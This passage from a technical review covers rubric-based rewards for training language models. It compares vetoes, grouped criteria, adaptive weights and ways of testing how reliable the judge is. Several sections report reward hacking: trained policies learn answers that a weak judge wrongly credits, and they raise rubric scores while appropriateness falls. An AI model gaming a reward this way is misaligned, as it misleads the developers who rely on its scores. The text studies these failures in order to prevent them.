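A veto also makes the judge's errors more harmful. If the judge wrongly fails a private message, the reward for an ideal answer falls from 1 to 0, whereas the weighted sum would still give it 0.83. With five veto criteria and an independent 5 per cent chance of a wrong failure on each, 23 per cent of flawless answers would get a reward of 0. Developers should therefore reserve vetoes for serious faults that the judge can identify reliably.

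*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a less strict version of the veto for questions about images. Each criterion is labeled essential or additional and scored from 0 to 1. The reward becomes zero if any essential score is below 0.5, or if two or more essential scores are at least 0.5 but below 1. Additional criteria can therefore raise the reward for an acceptable answer but can't make up for failure on the essential ones. The team trained only on questions where at least one of eight trial answers got no credit on an essential criterion, which left 9,551 of the 38,870 questions in one dataset.

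Their full method raised the average over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with checking only the final answer. It also changed how the judge worked and rescaled scores within each group, so the gain can't be attributed to the gate alone. The strict criteria that Loye and colleagues use for agents are narrower, since breaking one penalises only a single dimension and the others can still make up for it.

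### Groups of criteria that must hold together

Grouping is a compromise between a sum and a minimum. ProRubric, the method proposed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, divides a rubric into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if all its criteria hold:

$$R=\frac{W_1g_1+W_2g_2+\dots+W_Kg_K}{W_1+W_2+\dots+W_K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of groups, and $W_k$ is the total weight of the criteria in group $k$, ignoring minus signs. The verdict $g_k$ is 1 if the answer complies with every criterion in the group, which for a fault means avoiding it, and 0 otherwise. If the policy meets each criterion independently with probability $p_i$, a small increase in $p_i$ raises the expected reward at the following rate, where $j$ runs over the other criteria in the same group:

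$$\frac{W_k}{W_1+W_2+\dots+W_K}\prod_{j\neq i}p_j$$

In the manager's case, privacy shares a group with the message, which every answer except the blank one includes. Keeping the diagnosis private therefore earns 7/12 instead of 2/12, with the same weight. But if a group has five other criteria and the policy meets each half the time, their product is only 1/32, so meeting the sixth earns almost nothing.

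The choice of groups matters as much as the rule. If privacy is grouped with tone, and the message with the handover, Answer A scores 8/12 and Answer B scores 4/12, so the answer with the leak wins by more than it did under the sum. The developer needs to group a safety criterion with criteria that the competing answers already meet, and check the result on examples.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) represents the dependencies between criteria as a graph instead. This suits cases in which credit for one criterion makes sense only if the answer meets another. For example, a message should not earn credit for a clear handover date if it names nobody to take over. Someone has to specify these dependencies, whereas ProRubric needs only the groups.

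ProRubric uses a language model to form the groups once, before training. For a medical emergency, the groups might cover ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. The model rewrites each group as a short paragraph ending in a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. The training judge then gives one verdict per paragraph, so the rule depends on the judge noticing every missing part. In 36 per cent of the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a compound criterion.

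### What happened when ProRubric replaced the sum

The main results come from the medical experiment in which training with a weighted sum raised the model's score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria (coverage) but lowered its score on the physicians' held-out criteria (appropriateness). DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did not supply the training rewards, scored the answers. Each figure for a trained model is an average over three runs.

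| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |
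| Weighted sum plus an appropriateness criterion | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric plus an appropriateness criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 |

ProRubric beat the weighted sum on both measures but remained far below the untrained model on appropriateness. One test prompt was just "My baby has a fever". The model trained with the weighted sum replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both physician-written criteria, while the ProRubric model met both in about 5,300 characters. In general, the ProRubric model's answers were still more than three times as long as the untrained model's, because credit is added across groups, so extra material can earn more.

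In a repeat of the training runs, the weighted sum did much of its damage early, reducing appropriateness from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps. ProRubric's score was still 50.3 by then but fell to 35.3 by the end, so grouping mostly slowed the decline rather than preventing it. Adding a small penalty for drift from the starting model ($\beta=0.01$) helped ProRubric much more than the sum. ProRubric's appropriateness rose to 48.0 and its coverage was 30.5, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 for the sum.

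As expected, when all the criteria were in a single group and had to hold at once, about two thirds of the sets of sampled answers received identical rewards and gave the policy no training signal. Coverage was lower than with several groups, although appropriateness was about the same. Partial credit within each group worked as well as all-or-nothing credit, so the all-or-nothing rule may matter less than no longer rewarding each criterion separately.

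Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help, although raising a single weight fixes the manager's example. Critical criteria made up only 13.5 per cent of the medical lists. If all criteria had started with equal weight, tripling the weight of the critical ones and removing formatting and duplicate criteria would have given the critical ones about 38 per cent of the positive weight. The policy could still earn most of the reward from other criteria, which were often easier to meet.

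### Missing criteria or a faulty sum

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline in their trained models to what the rubrics left out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of it to compensation, where high scores on some criteria offset failures on others. The most useful test of the compensation explanation is to regroup the criteria without rewording them, because this changes only how the scores are combined.

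In medicine, regrouping raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9. Every run with grouped criteria scored higher than every run with summed criteria, and the gain was similar, at 7.9 points, with a judge from another model family, GPT-5.6-luna. This is good evidence that summing the criteria caused part of the decline. But regrouping recovered only 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, so other causes may explain much of the decline.

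Adding one criterion to the sum recovered 8.2 points, almost as much. The criterion was that the answer should address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Using it with ProRubric recovered 17.1 points, so missing criteria and compensation both seem to matter. Fixing both still left the model 11 points below where it started. But the added criterion had an advantage because it covered nearly the same things as the held-out criteria and carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight, much more than a typical item on a list of 20 or 30.

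ProRubric's result doesn't separate the two explanations either, because the failure clauses can penalise faults that no original criterion mentioned. Removing these clauses lowered the score by 2.3 points. In science, grouping the unchanged criteria or rating them together recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5, so the wording and content of the criteria mattered more than grouping them or rating them together. The experiment also didn't count false claims, one of the main problems that Mahmoud and colleagues found, so it can't show whether a different aggregation rule would reduce them.

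The manager's example shows why both explanations can be right. Answer A meets all three of the original criteria, so no way of combining the verdicts can rank it below Answer B. Once the rubric has a privacy criterion, the weights and groups determine whether the leak makes Answer A lose. A developer has to find missing requirements first and then check, for each serious one, which combinations of other criteria could make up for failing it.

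### Weights that change during training

Fixed weights can also keep rewarding something the policy already does well. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, adjust the weights for each group of answers. A judge scores every answer on each criterion from 0 to 10. The method then estimates how fully the better answers in the group satisfy criterion $k$, as a number $P_k$ between 0 and 1, and sets

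$$w'_k\propto w_k\,(1-P_k+\epsilon)^{\gamma}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is small, $\gamma$ is 2 in the main experiments, and the total weight stays the same. For one prompt, the model had to pretend to be Tong Chi Ming, a man living in the UK. Under the original weights, a detailed third-person profile earned the highest reward. The adjustment raised the weight of the first-person requirement from 37.5 to 78.2 per cent, and the model trained with the adjusted weights answered as Tong Chi Ming.

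The table gives average scores over six benchmarks of instruction following, writing, emotional intelligence, science and health. Each score for fixed or adaptive weights is the better of two results, one starting from equal weights and the other from weights GPT-4o chose.

| Model | Untrained | Veto | Minimum | Fixed weights | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.8 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 43.5 | 45.7 |
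| Qwen3-8B | 50.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 58.6 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 54.4 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 66.4 | 68.9 |

Vetoes and minimum scores did worse than fixed weights on all three models. Training with a veto lowered the largest model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, from 63.4 to 57.5. This suggests that vetoes and minimum scores reduce general quality, but it doesn't show that they protect poorly against serious faults, because the averages don't measure how often a model broke a hard rule.

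Adaptive weights carry a different risk for safety. Suppose the manager's privacy criterion has weight 4, so that under fixed weights a leak loses. The policy writes eight messages, all of which include the message to the team and have the right tone. One leaks the diagnosis but explains the handover. Of the seven private ones, three explain the handover and four don't. Using the share of answers that meet each criterion as $P_k$, and the ordinary weighted sum as the reward, the advantages are:

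| Message | Number | Fixed weights | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, explains the handover | 3 | +1.26 | +1.04 |
| Private, no handover | 4 | −0.63 | −1.00 |
| Leaks, explains the handover | 1 | −1.26 | +0.87 |

Because seven of the eight messages keep the diagnosis private, the privacy criterion's weight falls to a twelfth of the handover's, and training now reinforces the leak. The weight rises again if leaks become common, but with these starting weights, a message that includes the handover and leaks the diagnosis scores higher than one that does neither whenever leaks are less than about 0.87 times as common as missing handovers. Leaks could therefore persist in a steady minority of messages, which is a poor outcome when a single leak can do lasting harm.

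Huang and colleagues found that reweighting made little difference to pass rates on criteria that the untrained model already met well. The rates were 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points lower than with fixed weights in the general domain and 0.5 to 0.8 points higher in science. These averages cover many kinds of criteria and could easily hide an increase in a rare safety failure. They also warn that reweighting may amplify the effect of missing safety, privacy or fairness criteria. For criteria already in the rubric, a developer can reduce the risk by exempting the serious ones from reweighting or setting a minimum weight.

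### Trade-offs left to the judge

Some rubrics have no weights. The judge reads the criteria and returns an overall rating or picks the better answer, so it has to decide whether a missing handover is worse than a leaked diagnosis. A single overall rating did about as well as ProRubric in the medical experiment, but it leaves no record of how the judge weighed the criteria against each other.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, define when a rubric itself determines a winner. For each criterion, let $x_k$ be 1 if only the first answer meets it, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if they are equal. The rubric supports the first answer only if

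$$\min_{w\in\mathcal W}\ \sum_k w_kx_k>0$$

where $\mathcal W$ contains every set of weights the rubric allows. For the manager's two answers, the sum is the handover's weight minus privacy's. Without declared weights it could have either sign, so neither answer wins. If the developer states that privacy always counts for more than the handover, Answer B wins under every permitted weighting, even though nobody has chosen exact numbers.

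Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test whether judges respect this limit. Its 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks, such as arithmetic and unit conversion, include 1,345 conflicts, in which each answer is better on at least one criterion. In the main test, six open models received only the correct comparison for each criterion, so they couldn't misjudge the text. They were instructed to declare no winner in a conflict and not to use majority votes or invent weights. All six handled every pair without a conflict correctly, but they picked a winner in 9 to 81 per cent of the conflicts.

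Many of these choices depended on which answer came first. Across the six models, 577 choices stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order, and all of them favoured the answer that won on more criteria. If a rubric has one privacy criterion and several minor ones, a judge that chooses this way could prefer an answer that leaks private information because it meets more of the criteria.

Models that reasoned before answering followed the rule much better, breaking it in only 2 of 9,720 judgements of conflicts. But reasoning can't supply a priority that the rubric never states. GPT-6.1-sol, a stronger judge, read the full text of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders. It picked no winners when the rule for conflicts was explicit. When the trade-offs were unspecified, it picked a winner in 176 of 400 cases, and in 119 of those it didn't state the assumption behind its choice. The output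 format changed along with the instructions, which may account for some of the difference. Picking a winner is also reasonable when the instructions don't forbid it, so the main concern is that the judge often left its assumption unstated.

A developer who can't settle on exact weights can specify a range for each one. Pan and colleagues tested this on 30,425 conversation comparisons that people had judged on four criteria, including one for trust, ethics and safety. When every weight had to lie between 0.20 and 0.40, a response that won on the other three criteria always beat one that won only on safety. When they raised the maximum weight for safety to 0.55 and lowered the minimum for each criterion to 0.10, all 238 such conflicts became undecided, because safety could now outweigh the other three together. A developer building a training set could send cases like these to people before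 using them as rewards. If no gain elsewhere should ever excuse a safety failure, a range of weights isn't enough and the rubric needs a separate veto.

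## Checking that the judge applies the criteria

A criterion can have the right wording and enough weight and still fail because the judge misapplies it. In the earlier example, the judge passed 95 per cent of messages that kept information private and 40 per cent of those that leaked it, which made a privacy criterion with weight 4 have the effect of one with weight 2.2. A developer can find such errors before training by having experts mark a sample of answers against the same criteria and comparing their verdicts with the judge's. The choice of statistic for this comparison matters because the most serious faults are often rare.

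### Agreement when violations are rare

Suppose experts check 1,000 messages against the criterion "does not reveal the diagnosis" and find 50 leaks. Judge 1 passes every message, so it disagrees with the experts 50 times. Judge 2 catches 40 of the leaks but misses 10 and wrongly fails 40 of the other 950 messages, so it also disagrees with the experts 50 times.

| Measure | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
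| Percentage agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.59 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.03 | 0.59 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| False-positive rate | 100% | 20% |
| False-negative rate | 0% | 4.2% |

Percentage agreement is the share of verdicts that match, so it can't tell the two judges apart. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

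Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge and the experts each kept their overall rate of "met" verdicts but assigned them at random. For Judge 1, $p_e$ is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, the same as $p_o$, so kappa is 0. Judge 2 passes 920 messages, so its $p_e$ is 0.878 and its kappa is 0.59.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

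where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement to expect after pooling everyone's verdicts and pairing them at random. It can handle several judges, missing verdicts and graded scores, where confusing 1 with 5 can count for more than confusing 4 with 5.

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met". Each combines precision (the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right) with recall (the share of actual cases of that kind that the judge finds). Judge 1 scores 0.97 on "met" and 0 on "not met", so its macro-F1 is 0.49.

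The two error rates are the easiest to interpret. The false-positive rate is the share of leaking messages that the judge passes, and the false-negative rate is the share of messages that don't leak that it fails. If the criterion describes a fault and carries a negative weight, a false positive lowers the answer's score instead of raising it.

The criterion's effective weight is its stated weight multiplied by one minus the sum of the two error rates. This multiplier is 0 for Judge 1 and 0.76 for Judge 2.

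Judges with similar agreement can make opposite errors. *QUBRIC* (2026), which develops prompts and rubrics together for training, compared judges with human labels on 100 verdicts. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly passed 25 and wrongly failed none, while the Claude models wrongly passed almost none and wrongly failed 13 to 18. The best judge agreed with the human labels 86 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.70. The annotators could see the judges' verdicts and reasoning, which may have raised the agreement.

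Reporting only one kind of error can also mislead. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares two judges on 62 attempts by software agents to complete tasks, 52 of which failed. One judge passed 6 of the failed attempts and the other passed 9, giving false-positive rates of 11.5 and 17.3 per cent. But each judge also rejected 8 of the 10 successful attempts, so either would rarely reward an agent for succeeding.

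### Designing the test

A developer should report these figures for each criterion, because an average over a rubric can hide a judge that applies one criterion badly. In ProfBench, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 76.3 per cent overall, but 80.9 on physics tasks, 69.2 on chemistry tasks and 65.8 on criteria about style.

When violations are rare, a random sample contains too few of them to measure the judge's error rate precisely. Of 200 messages picked at random from the thousand, only about 10 would leak. If the judge missed 2 of those, its false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent. With 200 leaks and 40 misses, the range narrows to about 15 to 26 per cent. The developer can find more leaks by searching a large pool of answers for medical words and asking experts to confirm which ones leak. The judge shouldn't choose the sample, since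 it would leave out the leaks it can't recognise.

Oversampling changes some statistics, including kappa, even when the judge stays the same. Judge 2's kappa is 0.26 when 1 per cent of messages leak, 0.59 when 5 per cent do and 0.76 when half do. Its two error rates are the same in all three cases, provided the leaks are equally hard to spot in each. Reports should therefore give both error rates and the share of violations in the sample along with kappa. *QUBRIC* reports kappa because one type of criterion in its data is nearly always unmet, which inflates raw agreement.

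The judge's figures also need to be compared with how well people agree with each other. When Wang and colleagues had two more experts redo 1,127 of ProfBench's verdicts, agreement was 0.912 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. When experts agree this closely, a judge that often disagrees with them is probably making mistakes. But if two privacy specialists often disagree about whether phrases like "hopes she feels better soon" reveal an illness, rewriting the criterion will help more than replacing the judge.

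A judge's accuracy on one model's answers may not predict its accuracy on another's. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a small judge on reference answers and answers from one Qwen model, and its macro-F1 was 0.835. When they added answers from two other model families, it fell to 0.741. The original answers made up half of the larger set, so the judge's macro-F1 on the new answers alone was probably below 0.741.

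Training also changes the answers, so a developer should repeat the test for each new policy and on answers from later in training. In the medical experiment from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the share of positive-weight physician criteria that the training judge passed and a second judge failed rose from 27.5 per cent before training to between 44 and 46 per cent after it, in three separate runs.

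ProfBench's tasks are all in English, so a good result there is no evidence that a judge can recognise a polite refusal in Korean. A judge's errors can also differ between dialects and groups of people within one language.

### How a weak judge misdirected training

Before their training runs, Mahmoud and colleagues tested candidate judges on answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. They compared each judge's verdicts with the majority vote of the panel of three stronger judges. The table gives percentages of all verdicts.

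| Judge | Wrongly passed, medicine | Wrongly passed, science | Wrongly failed, medicine | Wrongly failed, science | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 92.6 | 93.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 90.4 | 90.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 82.9 | 75.8 |
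| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 61.9 | 67.5 |

The paper calls these false-positive and false-negative rates, but they and the agreement add up to 100 per cent, so they are shares of all judgements, not rates as defined above. If we assume that the answers met 30 per cent of the medical criteria, roughly the untrained model's share, GPT-4o-mini passed about 15 per cent of unmet criteria and failed about 23 per cent of met ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, concludes from the paper's figures that rubric judges err mostly by passing unmet criteria. Such errors are more numerous, but in medicine that is partly because the answers left most criteria unmet.

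The team then trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit on 300 test prompts and calculated the exploitation rate:

$$E=\frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

Under the weak judge, the share of the policy's apparent new gains that no panel judge accepted rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. Under the strong judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same rise under the weak judge as the original seven-billion-parameter policy, so using a more capable policy didn't solve the problem.

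Training explains little of the starting value of 39 per cent. If the estimate above is right, about 30 per cent of the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited were already unmet before training began. The later rise may have occurred because the policy learned to produce answers that the judge wrongly credits, or because it ran out of real improvements, which would leave errors as a larger share of any new credit. Either way, the reward became a worse guide to progress. On HealthBench, scored by another model, the policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

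Across all four runs, the wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size. The examples below apply the study's descriptions to the manager's message.

| Type of error | Share | Criterion | What the judge wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Says who takes over the work and from what date" | A message that names the colleague but gives no date |
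| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | "Tells the team to send urgent questions to Priya" | "Priya is covering the project" |
| Matching the topic instead of the claim | 29.4% | "Says that the Friday deadline has moved to Monday" | A message that mentions the deadlines but no change |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. This suggests a developer can check any judge for the same faults. However, one language model described each error and another sorted the descriptions, so some of the similarity may come from the method. Splitting compound criteria, as the rules for atomic criteria recommend, should reduce the first type. Asking the judge to quote the words that meet a criterion may help with the second.

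The panel's members also disagree with experts on some verdicts. On about 3,200 expert verdicts in each field, they had macro-F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B did about as well, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. The experts' labels therefore support ranking GPT-OSS-120B above GPT-4o-mini as a training judge, but they don't show that the panel is more accurate than GPT-OSS-120B. The comparison used other rubrics and answers from older GPT-4 models, so it doesn't test the panel on the long answers that the trained policies wrote.

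### Choosing a judge

The choice of judge can change the trained model considerably. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same four-billion-parameter model with five different judges, and the resulting scores varied substantially. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best judge alone. Giving confident judges more weight and excluding answers on which the judges strongly disagreed did better than any judge alone on HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond.

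Hard cases show the differences between judges more clearly than easy ones. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, the balanced accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 55.65 to 84.81 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet criteria, so a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50 per cent.

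The amount of compute a judge uses also matters, since each training step can require thousands of verdicts. In August 2026, Xie and colleagues studied whether models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters could serve as judges. They compared asking a model to write "yes" or "no" with using a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the verdict from the model's internal activations. GPT-4o supplied the labels for training and testing the probes.

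To check those labels, a member of the research team marked 100 answers without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts. This gave 600 decisions, with a weighted agreement of 90.9 per cent. Disagreements were mostly on softer criteria such as completeness, specificity and clarity. The weighting probably raises the agreement figure, because each rubric had two hard criteria of weight 3 and four soft ones of weight 1, so the hard criteria made up a third of the decisions but 60 per cent of the weight. The audit measures GPT-4o's reliability, and the small judges add their own errors to GPT-4o's.

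The researchers then used several of these judges to train the same policy on science questions. The table shows each judge's macro-F1 against GPT-4o's labels in the earlier test and the final score GPT-4o gave the policy trained with that judge.

| Judge | Macro-F1 | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | | 0.232 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
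| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B written verdict | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Training with the most accurate judge produced the weakest of the five policies. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave many answers rewards near the maximum, which left GRPO with little difference to learn from. Before choosing a judge, a developer should also check how much its rewards vary within groups of answers. Judging took 2.3 hours with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe and 25 hours with written verdicts. The probes had learned from GPT-4o, which also scored the policies, so some of the probes' advantage may not reflect better answers. Still, in a blind comparison, people preferred the policy trained with the 1.7B probe to the untrained one in 72 of 100 cases, which suggests that the training did improve the answers.

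A judge should also treat different models' answers evenly. For ProfBench, Wang and colleagues measure this with a bias index. For each of three models $g$, they calculate how far the judge's verdicts exceed the human ones on average:

$$b_g=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(v_i^{\text{judge}}-v_i^{\text{human}}\big)$$

The bias index is the largest $b_g$ minus the smallest. GPT-4.1 was too generous to all three models, by 5.5, 4.6 and 5.0 percentage points, so its index was only 0.9. Llama 3.1 8B marked one model down by 4.0 points and another up by 6.1, for an index of 10.1. The overall score is macro-F1 minus this index, so a point of bias counts as much as a point of macro-F1. Errors in opposite directions cancel out within $b_g$, so a judge with an index of zero can still be inaccurate.

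Longer reasoning before a verdict usually improved agreement with the experts but often increased bias. With low reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-120B had a macro-F1 of 77.3 and a bias index of 0.6. With high effort, these rose to 78.4 and 3.0. The team used high effort for physics, chemistry and style, and low effort for everything else, which gave an overall score of 78.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same score but cost $41.46 to run, compared with $0.70 for this combination. The team chose the combination after seeing the results, so its score on new tasks might be slightly lower.

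### When the judge marks its own answers

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether judges are more lenient with their own answers. They used tasks in which a program can verify every criterion, such as "contains no commas" or whether code passes a test. For each of 12 judges, they calculated

$$\frac{\text{false-positive rate on its own answers}}{\text{average false-positive rate on unrelated models' answers}}$$

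A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On instruction following, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. On code, the ratios were much higher for some judges, at 20.2 for GPT-5, 6.0 for GPT-OSS-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

GPT-5's ratio sounds worse than it is because it compares small error rates, and 97 per cent of the model's verdicts on code were correct. A strong programmer's mistakes may also be harder to spot. When the researchers compared only answers of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 on the two hardest groups, but GPT-OSS-120B's fell to between 1 and 2. Difficulty therefore explains part of the effect for some judges, but not all of it for GPT-5.

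No program can check the answers on HealthBench, so the researchers used a majority vote of five judges as the reference. GPT-5 overrated its own answers by 4.6 points out of 100 relative to other models' answers, and the smallest Gemma model did so by 10.9. The bias was stronger on criteria that describe faults and on those about communication and emergency referrals, so some of the criteria that matter most for safety are among the most affected. A vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias on the instruction-following tasks but didn't remove it. Dropping the criteria with low agreement between judges also reduced the bias, which made disagreement a useful warning sign.

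Pombal and colleagues didn't train any policies. GRPO would cancel out a bonus given equally to all of a policy's answers, but extra leniency toward failed criteria narrows the reward gap between good and bad answers. If Judge 2 came from the same family as the policy and passed 30 per cent of the policy's leaks instead of 20, the privacy criterion's effective weight would fall from 76 to 66 per cent of its stated weight.

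### Changing the order or the numbers

A judge's verdict shouldn't depend on the order in which the rubric lists the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa et al., 2026) tested this with judges that choose a score from a list of descriptions. For rubrics with five scores, it used ten orderings that put each score in each position twice, so an unbiased judge would choose each position 20 per cent of the time. When rating summaries of news articles, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4 per cent of the time and the first 11.5 per cent. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, and GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference.

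When a judge scored several criteria at once, their order also affected the scores. The effect was detectable in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, and in one case it moved the average score by 0.80 on a five-point scale. This could affect setups like that of Mahmoud and colleagues, whose judges mark a whole rubric in one call. When they had judges mark each medical criterion separately, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points, although this average could hide larger shifts on individual criteria.

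Small shifts can change which answer ranks first. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt twice, once with the scores in the usual order and once by averaging over the ten orderings. The top answer changed on 15 to 41 per cent of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of these changes probably happened because averaging broke ties. For judges that benefited from averaging, using three orderings gave about two thirds of the improvement in agreement with people, and random orderings worked as well as balanced ones.

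Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbers instead. Their judges scored each answer once on a scale where 5 meant excellent and once on a scale where 1 did, and the researchers converted the reversed score $s$ back with $6-s$. Because judges don't always repeat their own scores, the team also ran the normal scale twice and calculated

$$\Delta=A_{\text{repeat}}-A_{\text{reversed}}$$

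where each $A$ is the share of identical scores. On news summaries, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 looked equally robust at first, with 80.8 and 81.9 per cent agreement after the reversal. But Gemma repeated its own normal scores 97.7 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86.2 per cent, so reversing the scale cost Gemma 16.9 points and GPT-5.4 just 4.2.

Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the loss exceeded 2 points in 30 of 35 cases. A scale on which 1 is best is unusual, so some judges may have misapplied it, and the test doesn't establish that their normal scores are wrong. Still, averaging the two directions improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, usually by a small amount, though it requires running the judge twice.

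Kim and colleagues didn't test yes-or-no criteria. A developer could try something similar by asking the judge, in separate calls, whether a message keeps the diagnosis private and whether it reveals the diagnosis. If the judge answers yes to both, a person should check the message.

### Agreement on a faulty criterion

None of the measures in this section test whether a criterion is a good one. If the manager's rubric requires exactly three paragraphs, a good judge and a panel of experts will agree almost perfectly, and the policy will learn to write three paragraphs whether or not the team needs them. The expert rubric that wrongly said revenue had fallen in two of Intel's divisions would have the same problem, because a reliable judge would consistently mark the correct answer as wrong.

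ProfBench illustrates that experts can agree on how to apply criteria even when some of the criteria are faulty. Its experts agreed closely on whether answers met the criteria, yet Tkachenko and colleagues excluded its chemistry tasks because of faulty criteria. The agreement figure covers a sample from the whole benchmark, so agreement on chemistry may have been lower.

More agreement between judges doesn't solve this problem. In the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that the panel preferred the trained model only when judging with the rubric on 70 per cent of the prompts that had a majority winner in both comparisons. The figure was 76 per cent for prompts on which all three judges agreed in both comparisons.

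A developer can test the criterion itself by asking experts who haven't seen the rubric to compare pairs of answers in which only one answer meets the criterion. If the experts regularly prefer the answer that fails, the developer should revise the criterion before working further on the judge.

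## Testing the reward on altered and adversarial answers before training

A developer can test the rubric, its weights and the judge together by changing one thing in an answer and seeing whether the reward moves as it should. This is the easiest direct test of a rubric reward, because it needs only a few extra answers per prompt and no training. Software engineers check their tests in a similar way, by deliberately adding a fault to a working program and seeing whether any test fails.

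### Changing one thing in an answer

The test has five steps:

1. Score an answer with the rubric and the training judge.
2. Make one change whose effect on quality is clear in advance, such as adding a private detail or deleting essential advice.
3. Have a person, or a model other than the judge, confirm that the change is there and the rest of the answer is intact.
4. Score the altered answer, and compare the verdict on each criterion as well as the total reward.
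5. Score a paraphrase of the original answer as a control.

A paraphrase keeps the meaning, so it shouldn't change the reward. If it moves the reward by a point, a one-point change after an edit that changes the meaning is no evidence that the reward responded to that edit. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tests reward models with other harmless changes that could also serve as controls, such as synonyms, extra spaces around punctuation or an irrelevant web link after the request.

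The table applies the test to the ideal message C, which explains the handover and keeps the diagnosis private. It shows how the reward changes if the judge makes no mistakes. In the last column, privacy has a weight of 2 and a veto.

| Change to message C | No privacy criterion | Privacy weight 2 | Privacy weight 4 | Privacy veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add the diagnosis | 0 | −0.17 | −0.29 | −1 |
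| Delete the handover | −0.30 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.25 |

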